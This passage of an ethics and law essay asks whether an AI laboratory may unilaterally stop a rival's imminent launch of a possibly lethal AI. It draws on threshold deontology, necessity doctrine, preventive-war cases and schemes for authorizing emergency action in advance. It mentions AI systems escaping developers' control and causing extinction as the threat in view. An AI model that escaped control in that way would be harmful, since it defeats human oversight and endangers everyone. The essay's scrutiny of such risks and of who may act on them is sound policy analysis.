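Walzer's position is close to threshold deontology. Deontologists think there are things we may not do to people even to bring about better results. Threshold deontologists agree, but only until the consequences of obeying the rule become bad enough. They hold that we may not kill one innocent person to save five, but that we may once enough lives are at stake, perhaps a million.

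In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) reports Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are arbitrary, and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives saved for each person killed. If 999 people are in a burning building and we can save them only by killing a bystander, we must let them die. If one more person then wanders into the building, we may kill the bystander and save all thousand. It is odd that the 999 can be saved only because someone else is now in danger too.

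A defender can reply that many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, the certainty of extinction would be well above any plausible threshold. This reply seems good enough for Walzer's purposes, and *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund 2011) defends his doctrine as "tightly cabined". The reply is less helpful to the laboratory, which doesn't know that extinction is certain and has to decide how to weigh a chance of it.

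### A small chance of losing everything

The obvious method is to count expected deaths, as in the earlier comparison with HSE's limits. By that count, even a 0.1% chance of extinction exceeds most thresholds. In the table, we assume that an action would remove the whole risk and that it is permissible to kill one innocent person for every thousand expected lives saved.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Killings the rule would allow |
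|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 800,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 8,000 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 8 |

If we also count 10 trillion people who might live in the future, even the one-in-a-million chance would permit about 10,000 killings. The constraint against killing the innocent would then place almost no limit on anyone who worried about extinction. Nobody can show that the chance of a strange disaster is less than one in a million, so a person who wanted to attack a laboratory could always calculate enough expected deaths to justify it.

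The rival could use the same reasoning. It might claim that its AI would help prevent a deadly pandemic, so shutting it down would raise the chance of extinction by 0.1%. The rule would then permit each laboratory to attack the other. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* asks whether our enemies could use Walzer's doctrine too.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some minimum, such as 1%, when deciding whether an emergency permits someone to break the rules. The minimum has to apply to a whole course of conduct. If a company launched a hundred systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of killing everyone, every launch would fall below the minimum, but together they would carry a risk of about 9.5%. The test must also use the amount by which the action reduces the risk, so the laboratory must subtract any danger from its own AI.

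A minimum probability is not enough, because a frightened person can guess a higher number, so there should also be a minimum standard of evidence. The laboratory should be able to say which system is dangerous, how it would escape control and why existing safeguards would fail, and people with no stake in the answer should be able to check this. More drastic measures should require more evidence, from very little for telephoning a minister to a great deal for stopping AI training everywhere for ten years.

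Builders still have to take small risks seriously. A 0.1% chance of extinction may be too small to excuse an attack on a company but too large for the company to impose on everyone. In both cases, whoever wants to do something that normally needs other people's permission has to justify it.

### Necessity in court

Courts have faced similar questions on a smaller scale. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder because they had killed and eaten a cabin boy after weeks adrift in a lifeboat. Lord Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He worried that the strong would decide that the weak should die. The Crown then reduced the sailors' death sentences to six months in prison, but their murder convictions stood.

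English judges have since been more flexible. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins because both would otherwise die, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker girl. One of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, relied on a test from the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen. The test requires that the act be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, that it do no more than is reasonably necessary, and that the harm it causes not be disproportionate to the harm it avoids.

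A company on trial for breaking into a rival's computers might appeal to a rule like this. A state that broke its obligations to another state would have to rely on Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The state can plead necessity only if:

- its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
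- the act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
- the obligation itself does not rule out the plea;
- the state did not contribute to the situation.

Necessity cannot excuse breaches of the most basic rules, such as the ban on aggression, so it would not cover a large attack on another country's data centres. A state that successfully pleads necessity must still resume complying with its obligations once the danger ends, and it may have to pay compensation.

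The Commission's example of a good case is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters, and began leaking oil. After other methods had failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. The danger was obvious, and no state protested.

Hungary had a weaker case. In 1977 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube, but in 1989 it suspended and later abandoned its part of the work because it feared for its drinking water and wildlife. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest. But it found that the dangers in 1989 were uncertain and not imminent, and that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, such as treating the water. Hungary had also helped to bring about the situation, because it had signed the treaty knowing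 that the project would affect the environment and had asked Czechoslovakia to speed up the work only months before stopping. The court added that a state which pleads necessity is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions.

In a 1996 opinion, the World Court said it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's existence is at stake. This leaves some room for states under attack to cite survival as a special reason, but not for companies to do so.

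### Applying the conditions to an AI catastrophe

The danger would be grave enough, but the laboratory's first difficulty is showing that it is imminent. In 1940 the British could see what German armies had done to France, whereas a laboratory would mostly have test results and arguments. People usually learn how close a danger is from earlier failures, but the first AI capable of killing everyone that escapes control might leave nobody to learn from it. Smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face attack, show that developers can lose control of their systems, but they don't show that the next system will kill everyone.

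In the Gabčíkovo case, the court held that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was already clearly certain and inevitable. The Commission's commentary on Article 25 is somewhat more generous and allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. This seems a fair standard for AI too. It would not support action against every company that hoped to build a superintelligence one day. The use of force against such distant threats is a separate question.

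The laboratory must also have no other way of preventing the launch. Warnings and persuasion count as other ways, even if they are slow or embarrassing. The laboratory could show its evidence to governments, the press and the rival's engineers, who would die too. If each of these three attempts had an independent 30% chance of stopping the launch, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66%. The laboratory could reasonably answer that a 34% chance of failure is far too high, or that a warning might make the rival launch sooner. But it has to support that argument with evidence rather than assume that nobody would have listened.

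An American appeals court applied this condition very strictly in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). Protesters had disrupted a tax office because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. The court held that such protesters can never plead necessity, because Congress can always change its mind and people can always petition it. That reasoning would be too strict for a launch three weeks away, but it applies much better to a laboratory that has had five years to persuade legislators and has used that time to prepare to act alone.

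Smaller measures also count as alternatives, so if the laboratory can delay this one launch, it has no necessity argument for stopping everybody's training. A short delay would do less harm to other countries' essential interests than a shutdown that took away their control over much of their medicine, defence and research for years.

The hardest condition for the laboratory to meet may be that it must not have contributed to the situation. If Critch is right that plans for a pivotal act make rivals hurry, the laboratory's preparations helped create the emergency. Churchill's Norwegian plan had this effect. Germany invaded Norway the day after Britain laid its mines, and Walzer says the invasion was mainly a response to months of British planning that Hitler's agents had discovered. Churchill had hoped for a German response, but Britain was not ready to defend the country it had made vulnerable.

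Most leading AI companies would have trouble meeting the same condition, because each has helped create the race that it says leaves it no choice. Under the Commission's commentary, only a substantial contribution rules out the plea, so a small laboratory that only published safety research might still qualify. The governments that contributed least mostly lack advanced AI industries, and they are also the least able to stop a launch.

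Someone who contributed to a danger can still be justified in acting to prevent it. A man who carelessly starts a fire may break down a neighbour's door to rescue her children. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law, someone who recklessly or negligently creates an emergency can't use necessity as a defence to crimes for which recklessness or negligence is enough. The man may have been right to break down the door, but he is still accountable for the fire. Without some rule like this, an actor could gain new powers by creating the danger that seemed to require them.

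Builders who claim necessity have to meet the same conditions. A company might say that it must launch first because a hostile state is about to build a worse system. It would need to show evidence that the state was close and explain why agreements, export controls or better security would not work. Its launch would also put every other country at risk. If that risk included a 10% chance of extinction, it would seriously impair everyone's essential interests, and the plea would fail unless the launch clearly lowered the total risk.

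### Waiting for certainty

The strongest objection to all these conditions is that someone who waits until she can prove they are met may act too late. Suppose that 5% of new systems are lethal, and that a test flags 90% of the lethal systems but also 20% of the harmless ones. After one warning, the chance that the system is lethal is only about 19%. The laboratory might insist on more warnings from independent tests of the same quality.

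| Warnings required | Chance that a system with this many warnings is lethal | Lethal systems that escape action |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | 10% |
| Two | 52% | 19% |
| Three | 83% | 27% |

To be 83% confident, the laboratory must let through more than a quarter of the systems that would kill everyone. Missing that many to avoid false alarms would be terrible, because the danger allows no second attempt. Walzer doesn't require certainty either. He says a leader who makes the wager "can never hope to be sure" and may never learn whether the crime was necessary.

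So the reply succeeds against anyone who demands proof, and it supports acting early with something small, such as delaying the launch a few weeks while other people run the remaining tests. It doesn't show that one warning is enough for a worldwide shutdown, since four out of five such shutdowns would be mistakes. The laboratory's position is strongest if it has no small measure to take, perhaps because the rival would hide its system and launch it as soon as anyone interfered. The laboratory would then have to choose between acting drastically on incomplete evidence and risking harm that nobody could later correct.

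Even then, an actor who pleads necessity normally decides first and answers to somebody else afterwards. The hiker faces the cabin's owner, Dudley and Stephens faced a court, and Hungary had to defend itself before judges it had not chosen alone. A laboratory that can switch off computers anywhere in the world may be too powerful for any court to control. The laboratory would then be the only answer to Lord Coleridge's question of who judges the necessity, which is one reason for governments to set up emergency powers beforehand. If they haven't, the laboratory would have to make itself answerable to a court by publishing its evidence, giving outsiders the means to end the shutdown, and accepting punishment if they decide that the shutdown was wrong.

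## What the ethics of preventive intervention implies

A plea of necessity covers only imminent danger, but many people who want to stop AI development fear systems still years away. States have argued for nearly two centuries about whether they may use force that early. Preemptive force is used against an attack that is about to begin, and preventive force against a threat that may arise later.

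The shutdown case involves both preemption and prevention. The rival will launch within weeks, so stopping it is close to preemption. But the laboratory would also stop every other developer, most of whom are far from building a lethal system, and stopping them is purely preventive.

### The *Caroline* and Article 51

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island in the Niagara River and fired on the Canadian bank. An American steamer, the *Caroline*, brought them supplies. A British force crossed into the United States at night, seized and burned the *Caroline*, and killed at least one American. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, told Britain that it had to show an overwhelming necessity that left "no choice of means" and no moment for deliberation, and that the force it used had to be proportionate.

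The two governments accepted this test but did not agree on whether the raid had passed it, as the political scientist Michael Doyle explained in the Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), a discussion of his book of the same name. People still disagree about the raid. *The Merits of the Case* quotes an English lawyer who defended it in 1842 and a modern historian who thought it "hardly met" Webster's requirements.

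The UN Charter of 1945 looks stricter. Under *Article 51*, states keep their "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Some lawyers conclude that a state must wait until it is attacked, while others think the word "inherent" preserves the older right to preempt. *Taming the Doctrine of PreEmption* (2015) says that anticipatory self-defence requires virtual certainty about the time, place and author of the coming attack, while preventive self-defence does not.

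Doyle looked for uses of force that met Webster's test and found only one that came close, by the Netherlands against Japan on 8 December 1941. The laboratory wouldn't meet it either, even if it acted only against the rival, because a few weeks is plenty of time to deliberate.

### Why most writers reject a general right of prevention

We may not normally attack someone who hasn't yet done anything wrong. McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, imagines leaders who are planning an aggressive war for next year, while their soldiers drill as usual and suspect nothing. He thinks the leaders may be liable to preventive force, because planning and preparing for a crime can themselves be crimes. The soldiers' liability is harder to explain. That they will fight later isn't enough to make them liable, since in a long war the same is true of schoolchildren whom the army will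 soon conscript. McMahan suggests that the soldiers are liable because they chose to join an organization that obeys orders, and had the bad luck to serve leaders who were plotting aggression. He admits that this explanation isn't fully satisfactory.

The rival in the shutdown case has gone well beyond planning. Its engineers also know what they are building, so they have weaker grounds for complaint than McMahan's soldiers. A small company that might turn to AGI in five years is more like the schoolchildren, and the shutdown would stop it too.

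Another objection is that the attacker may be wrong about the future. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, notes that even apparent preparations for war can be a bluff. In October 1973 Henry Kissinger raised the alert level of American nuclear forces just to warn the Soviet Union to stay out of a conflict, and Soviet leaders might have thought an attack was coming. More distant threats are much easier to misjudge. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 on the grounds that it was close to using weapons of mass destruction or giving them to terrorists, but it was nowhere near doing either.

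The American official John Bolton then said the issue had been Iraq's capability and mentioned its "coterie" of scientists. Shue replies that at least half the world's governments probably employ scientists who could build nuclear weapons. Treating engineers and chips as evidence of a lethal AI project would be just as indiscriminate.

The most influential objection is that a general permission to strike first would make everyone more dangerous. Suppose a state loses 100 if its rival strikes first, 40 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither strikes. Waiting is then better if the rival's chance of striking is below 40%. If most states obey a rule against striking first, that chance might be 5%, and the expected loss from waiting is only 5. If the rule disappears and the chance rises to 50%, the expected loss from waiting is 50, which is more than the 40 lost by striking. The rival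 can do the same calculation, which gives each state even more reason to strike.

Shue takes this argument from the economist Thomas Schelling and makes one exception, for an enemy who will attack whatever we do, because threatening it can't make it more hostile. Some terrorists may be like this, but AI companies mostly aren't. If Critch is right that plans for a pivotal act make rivals hurry, these companies respond to threats in the way that makes a general permission dangerous.

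Companies that say they must launch before a hostile state does are also reasoning preventively, and the hostile state could use the same excuse.

### Walzer, Luban and Doyle on acting early

Walzer rejects purely preventive war but thinks Webster's standard is too strict. He would let a state strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", which requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation where waiting greatly increases the risk. Neither boasting nor an ordinary arms race counts as such a threat.

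Walzer's example is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967. In the previous three weeks, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Its president had announced that if war came, the goal would be Israel's destruction. Walzer thinks Egypt probably didn't intend to start the war itself. But Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, whereas Israel relied on reservists who couldn't stay mobilized for long.

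We should be careful about treating the 1967 Six-Day War as a legal precedent. Opinio Juris' *Does the Six Day War Support “Elongated” Imminence?* (2013) points out that Israel's foreign minister called the blockade itself an act of war. If Israel thought it was answering an attack, we can learn little from other countries' reactions about whether they accept anticipatory force.

The philosopher David Luban argues in *Preventive War* (Luban 2004) that whether a country may strike first should depend on how likely an attack is rather than how soon it will come. He allows preventive war against a "rogue state" that is militaristic, has an ideology favouring violence and a record of acting on it, and is building up the power to threaten others. Only the threatened country may fight such a war, and the threat must be of an armed attack on its people's basic rights, because a rule that also covered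 economic interests could have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

Luban also refuses to add up small risks until they look like a certainty. If an enemy has a 10% chance of attacking each year, the chance of at least one attack passes 80% after about fifteen years. He wouldn't call that attack imminent, because the total mostly reflects the possibility that something will change. This is consistent with adding up the risks of launches that one company already plans, as the previous section recommended. But if the worry is only that some unknown company may one day decide to build a lethal system, we have a reason to regulate but no one to use force against.

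An AI company doesn't intend to injure anyone, so neither Walzer's nor Luban's argument for attacking first applies to it. Luban deliberately excludes unintended harms, since otherwise countries could attack any state that knowingly emitted large amounts of greenhouse gas. He objects to a wider rule because it would allow too many wars. A rule limited to human extinction would allow far fewer wars than one covering pollution, but it might still allow too many, because everyone on Earth would be a potential victim. Luban lets only potential victims attack, so his limit would exclude nobody, and the most frightened state could decide for all the others.

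Doyle offers a more general test with four standards. In his book, as quoted by the Cato Institute, *lethality* is the likely loss of life if the threat remains, and *likelihood* is the probability that the threat will occur. *Legitimacy* here means that the response is proportionate, necessary and the result of deliberation, which is narrower than the right to decide for others. *Legality* concerns whether the threat and the response are lawful. According to Wachter's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, Doyle thought that the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 met these standards, that the 2003 invasion of Iraq did not, and that an attack on Iran would not have met them on the information available when he wrote.

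Doyle adds a procedure to the standards. Under it, if terrorists have bought a nuclear weapon and their host country won't arrest them, the American president should consult Congress and then ask the Security Council to authorize force. If another country vetoes this without good reason, the president should return to Congress, try diplomacy once more, and then strike as narrowly as possible. A national commission and an international one should investigate afterwards.

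Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, objected at the same Carnegie Council event that a clever lawyer could make almost any threat fit the four standards. In 2000 he had attended three days of talks with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-il, who had weapons and made threats. Koh could have written a case for bombing him, but years of diplomacy followed. He would ban unilateral strikes outright and let a leader who broke the ban plead necessity later. Without a ban, he said, the decision to use force passes to "the least rational calculator", which is close to the unilateralist's curse.

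Doyle replied that he would rather have a president argue the case before acting than think of excuses afterwards. That seems right when there is time, and the laboratory has at least a few weeks.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. The attack killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear bombs, and that attacking it once it was running would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

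Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors. The United States voted for the resolution, but the Council imposed no sanctions.

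Luban's narrower permission might have allowed the raid. He writes that Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes could have justified preventive war by Iran or Israel, though not by the United States.

Whether Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor worked is still disputed. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991, and the raid's defenders give Israel some of the credit. But after the war, inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's earlier efforts had been unfocused and that the attack led Saddam to pursue a weapon seriously and in secret. Defenders can answer that he wanted one anyway and that losing the reactor delayed him by years.

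Both sides may be partly right, since a strike can delay the visible project and speed up a hidden one. An attack on a known data centre could have the same effect. The developer would learn to hide its next system, and people who had thought the work unnecessary might start to support it.

### Kosovo

Kosovo was a province of Yugoslavia where government forces were killing ethnic Albanians and driving them from their homes. After peace talks failed, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999. The Security Council had not authorized the bombing, and Russia and China would have vetoed any resolution to authorize it. Two days into the campaign, a Russian proposal to condemn the bombing lost in the Council by twelve votes to three.

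Human Rights Watch estimates that NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia killed about 500 civilians. Yugoslav forces expelled more than 800,000 Albanians from Kosovo, most of them after the bombing began. The forces withdrew in June, and most of the refugees soon returned.

The Independent International Commission on Kosovo concluded in 2000 that NATO's 1999 bombing campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it. The commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and because the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression.

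Both of those reasons mainly concern whether an intervention is justified rather than who has standing to carry it out. The commission worried about the gap between law and legitimacy and wanted states to agree on clearer rules, so a company can't use the commission's phrase as a general licence to break the law for a good cause.

NATO's best claim to standing was that it didn't act on one government's judgement. Koh, a senior American human rights official at the time, stressed that the United States had to persuade its allies, which a country striking alone doesn't have to do. When colleagues asked him whether an international court might prosecute them, he offered to defend them but told them to act only if it was right, not because they thought they had "a free pass".

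### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the underground plant at Fordow, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found it in breach of its obligations just before Israel attacked. But American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026.

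Governments invoke Article 51 far more often than they used to, according to the Better World Campaign. Israel and the United States both relied on it in 2025. Israel argued that it faced an imminent threat to its existence and that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. The United States said it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel.

Many international lawyers reject the claim of imminence because Iran had no finished weapon and no known decision to use one. Defenders answer that a country that waits until the weapon is finished may act too late. The argument from an existing conflict is harder to assess because it depends on whether earlier missile exchanges and attacks by Iran's allies amounted to one continuing war. Even if they did, each use of force must still be necessary and proportionate. As in 1967, the claim that war has already begun gives little support to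 a general right of prevention.

The Security Council can't settle the matter, because the United States can veto any resolution. The strikes also made Iran's programme harder to assess. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July 2025, and outsiders could no longer be sure where its most highly enriched uranium was.

### The Responsibility to Protect

After the Kosovo war, Canada set up a commission to work out when outsiders may use force to protect people whose own state is harming them or failing to protect them. Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), set six conditions for using force. In 2005, UN members accepted a narrower version that covers only genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and leaves decisions about force to the Security Council. The original conditions are more useful here because causing human extinction by accident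 would not be any of those crimes.

*Just cause* requires actual or feared large-scale loss of life. A launch would easily qualify if there were good evidence that it was likely to kill everyone. A company's general ambition to build superintelligence would not be enough.

*Right intention* requires that the main purpose of an intervention be to prevent suffering. The laboratory in the shutdown case is assumed to meet this condition, but a real laboratory would also be removing its competitors. The commission thought intentions were more trustworthy when several countries acted together with the support of the people they meant to help. A laboratory could offer some of the same reassurance by giving up any commercial gain from the shutdown.

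McMahan reads *last resort* as requiring that intervention be necessary, not that the intervener try every alternative first. On this reading, a state may act early if it can avert the threat now but won't be able to later. An intervener could meet this condition against a rival about to launch in secret, but hardly against every developer in the world.

*Proportionality* requires the intervener to use the least force, for the shortest time, that will protect people. Like the plea of necessity, it favours delaying one launch over stopping all large training runs indefinitely.

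The intervener also needs reasonable prospects of success and must not make things worse. Suppose the rival's launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone. An intervention has a 60% chance of stopping the launch, but if it fails, the rival hurries and the risk rises to 35%. Intervening therefore lowers the risk from the rival to 14%. If the laboratory's own AI adds an independent 5% chance of extinction, the total risk is about 18%, only slightly below 20%. If its AI adds more than about 7%, the total exceeds 20% and the laboratory should leave the rival alone.

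The laboratory most clearly fails the criterion of *right authority*, because it is a private company. The commission thought the Security Council was the best body to authorize force, and looked to the General Assembly or regional organizations if the Council failed to act. A state would also have difficulty getting authorization, because the leading AI projects are in the United States and China, and each country can veto any Security Council resolution against its own companies.

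### Where the analogy breaks down

*The "Bush doctrine"* compares preventive war with humanitarian intervention and finds that they differ mainly in whom they protect. Preventive war protects the intervener's people, while humanitarian intervention protects the target's. Stopping another state from building a lethal AI would protect both, so the cause would be better than in most preventive wars.

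It also makes force harder to justify as a last resort. Israel couldn't expect to persuade Iraq that an Iraqi bomb would be bad for Iraq, but a government that came to believe its own company was about to kill everyone would have every reason to stop the company. If the government looks at the evidence and still disagrees, the intervener should wonder whether it has made a mistake. But money or fear of falling behind might bias the government, so its disagreement doesn't prove the intervener wrong.

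Deterrence works less well for AI than for weapons. Doyle thinks Saddam Hussein didn't use chemical weapons against American forces or Israel because he feared the response. But the threat of retaliation can't prevent an accident, and no one could carry it out if everyone were dead. This is the best reason for allowing earlier action against AI than against a nuclear programme, where years usually pass between the first reactor and a bomb that someone wants to use.

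But the evidence about AI is usually worse. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. They can also count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips can train a medical system or a lethal one, and a finished model can be copied to another building in hours. Even its developers may not know what it can do until they test it, and they may misread the results. So the case for acting earlier is strongest when the intervener is least able to show that it is right. A government could reduce this problem by insisting on inspections before it considered force. A refusal would then be some evidence of danger, though a company might also refuse because it has ordinary secrets to protect.

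The laboratory's intervention also differs from the bombing of Osirak because its own AI could cause the very disaster it was meant to prevent. The aircraft that bombed Osirak might have missed or started a war, but they could not themselves have become an Iraqi nuclear weapon. A state could avoid this danger by cutting off a data centre's electricity or chip supply, but if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, the state would have to weigh the risk of war instead.

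## Ways to authorize decisive action in advance

A fire brigade can break down a stranger's door without asking her. It doesn't have to plead necessity, because a legislature gave it this power beforehand, and she can complain to a court afterwards. States could give somebody a similar power to stop a dangerous AI launch. Advance authorization of this kind is permission for decisive action, given beforehand by an accepted procedure, with stated triggers, limits and review. It has to settle at least six matters:

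- who may trigger the action, and whether they can do so alone;
- what evidence they need, and who else must see it;
- what they may do, from pausing one training run to bombing a data centre;
- when the permission expires;
- who reviews the decision, and whether the actor can block the review;
- who compensates the people it harms if the alarm was false.

If the permission leaves one of these open, whoever acts will settle it for themselves.

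### United Nations mandates

The Security Council can authorize force against a threat to international peace if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favor and no permanent member vetoes. The threat doesn't have to be military. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace and security, though it didn't authorize force. It could presumably call a lethal AI the same.

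The UN Security Council's past mandates have been clearer about when force may begin than about when it must end. In November 1990, Resolution 678 gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait, after which states helping Kuwait could use "all necessary means". The resolution had no expiry date, and the United States and Britain still cited it in 2003 as part of their legal case for invading Iraq. In March 2011, Resolution 1973 authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya but ruled out a foreign occupation. NATO's bombing helped rebels overthrow the government. Russia and China, which had abstained, complained that this went far beyond protecting civilians, and Russia pointed to Libya when it opposed a resolution on Syria later that year.

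The legal scholar David Caron described a further problem, the "reverse veto". A mandate without an expiry date lasts until the Council passes a resolution to end it, which any permanent member can veto. The United States or China could therefore keep a worldwide AI shutdown in force after almost everyone else wanted it lifted. An expiry date creates the opposite problem, because either country could then end the shutdown by vetoing its renewal.

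The General Assembly created a way around the veto in 1950 with the Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures by a two-thirds majority. Nine Council members can call the session, and no permanent member can veto the call. The Council has used this route several times, including over Suez in 1956 and Ukraine in 2022.

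But the Assembly can only recommend action, so its vote would not oblige the rival's government to do anything. The resolution also mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, which probably would not cover a launch that a company was still preparing. A vote by two-thirds of the world's governments would still show that an intervention had wide support, which a laboratory could not show.

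### Emergency powers that expire

In a crisis, the Roman Republic could give one man exceptional power for a short time. The Senate usually asked a consul to name a dictator for a particular task, such as fighting a war. By custom he served for no more than six months and was expected to resign sooner if he finished the task. According to tradition, Cincinnatus defeated Rome's enemies in about two weeks and went back to his farm.

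The Roman dictator didn't declare the emergency or appoint himself, and he couldn't extend his own term. These limits worked for a long time, but they depended on the dictator being weaker than the rest of the state combined. Sulla, who had captured Rome with his army, took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Similar limits would be hard to enforce on a laboratory with an AI that no government can resist, because its position would be much more like Sulla's than Cincinnatus's.

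The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a modern version for terrorist attacks in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then continue the emergency for two or three months, but the next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and any later extension 80%. Members of the opposition would lead the committees overseeing the government, and the government would compensate innocent people it detained. South Africa's constitution already has a milder form of these rising thresholds, with a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

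Requiring rising majorities to extend an emergency makes it easy to start and hard to prolong. After about seven months, an extension needs 80% of the vote, so just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency. This is sensible if the main danger is a government that wants to keep its new powers, and if life after the emergency is reasonably safe. Neither assumption clearly holds for AI. If the rival's system is still lethal after seven months, just over a fifth of the legislators could block a justified extension and let the system launch.

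One way to deal with this is to require the rising majorities only for the exceptional powers. An emergency order could stop one launch for a few weeks while legislators decided whether to ban such systems by ordinary law. The ban could last as long as a majority supported it, but permission to raid buildings or disable computers without a warrant would soon expire.

### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

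Buchanan and Keohane applied the idea of advance authorization to preventive war in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They argue that such a war can be justified only within institutions that protect vulnerable countries from unjustified attack without making the cost of inaction unacceptable. Their scheme works as follows:

1. A state that wants to use force enters into a contract with a diverse group of other states. It agrees in advance to let an impartial body evaluate what it does.
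2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council, where other states can argue against it.
3. If the Council approves, the state may act.
4. Afterwards, the impartial body checks whether each side's statements were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
5. Depending on the findings, either the states that intervened or the states that opposed them face penalties.
6. If the Council blocks the proposal, the state can take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own checks before and after the action.

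The scheme's most unusual feature is that it penalizes reckless obstruction as well as reckless action. A state normally faces no penalty for vetoing a justified intervention, so it can refuse out of self-interest.

A powerful state might promise to pay for its mistakes and then refuse. Buchanan and Keohane suggest making it place assets in escrow first, as the United States and Iran did in settling the hostage crisis in 1981. Suppose a state would gain 30 by crippling a rival's AI industry, whether or not the rival was dangerous. If it must deposit 100, which it loses if reviewers find against it, it gains on average only if the chance of a finding in its favor is above 70%. Without the deposit, it could refuse to pay and still gain 30 if the reviewers found against it.

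An intervener with a veto on the Council might also use it to block the later review. Buchanan and Keohane, adapting an idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck, propose that the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural matters.

States would have some reason to use the scheme, since allies are more willing to share the cost of an approved war. *The Preventive Use of Force* notes that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 war against Iraq, which the Council had authorized. When the article appeared, the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion, which it had launched without the Council's authorization.

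### Objections to the scheme

Banta (2018) groups this scheme with Doyle's as the most sophisticated proposals for what he calls cosmopolitan preventive war, but sophisticated procedures don't remove the moral doubt about prevention. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply in the same journal, disputes on moral grounds that preventive force can be justified at all. A careful vote may make it more likely that a threat is real, but the attack will still harm some people who have threatened nobody.

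The fallback coalition could also approve action that starts a war between great powers. The veto reduces that risk by stopping the Council from acting when those powers are in sharp conflict. Buchanan and Keohane themselves quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit. Approval by a coalition of democracies would not make an attack on a data centre in China any safer.

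A second forum also gives a bad proposal a second chance at approval. If each forum wrongly approves 10% of bad proposals, and their errors are independent, at least one forum will approve 19% of them. The coalition could reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence than the Council does, though the intervener would object that a self-interested veto had made its task harder.

For AI, the review may be the weakest part. Nobody will be left to penalize opponents who block an intervention if the AI then kills everyone. If the intervention goes ahead and destroys the rival's system, reviewers may never learn whether that system was lethal. An authorization should therefore require the intervener to seize and preserve the system where it safely can, so that others can examine it.

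The reviewers also shouldn't punish an intervener just because the system turns out to be harmless. A state might honestly report a 20% chance of extinction, which could justify a short delay even though the alarm would be false four times out of five. Buchanan and Keohane's test is workable here because their reviewers would consider whether the justification was reasonable as well as whether the facts were correct. They would pass a state that had good grounds for reporting 20%, but not one that claimed certainty.

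### Agreeing to be stopped

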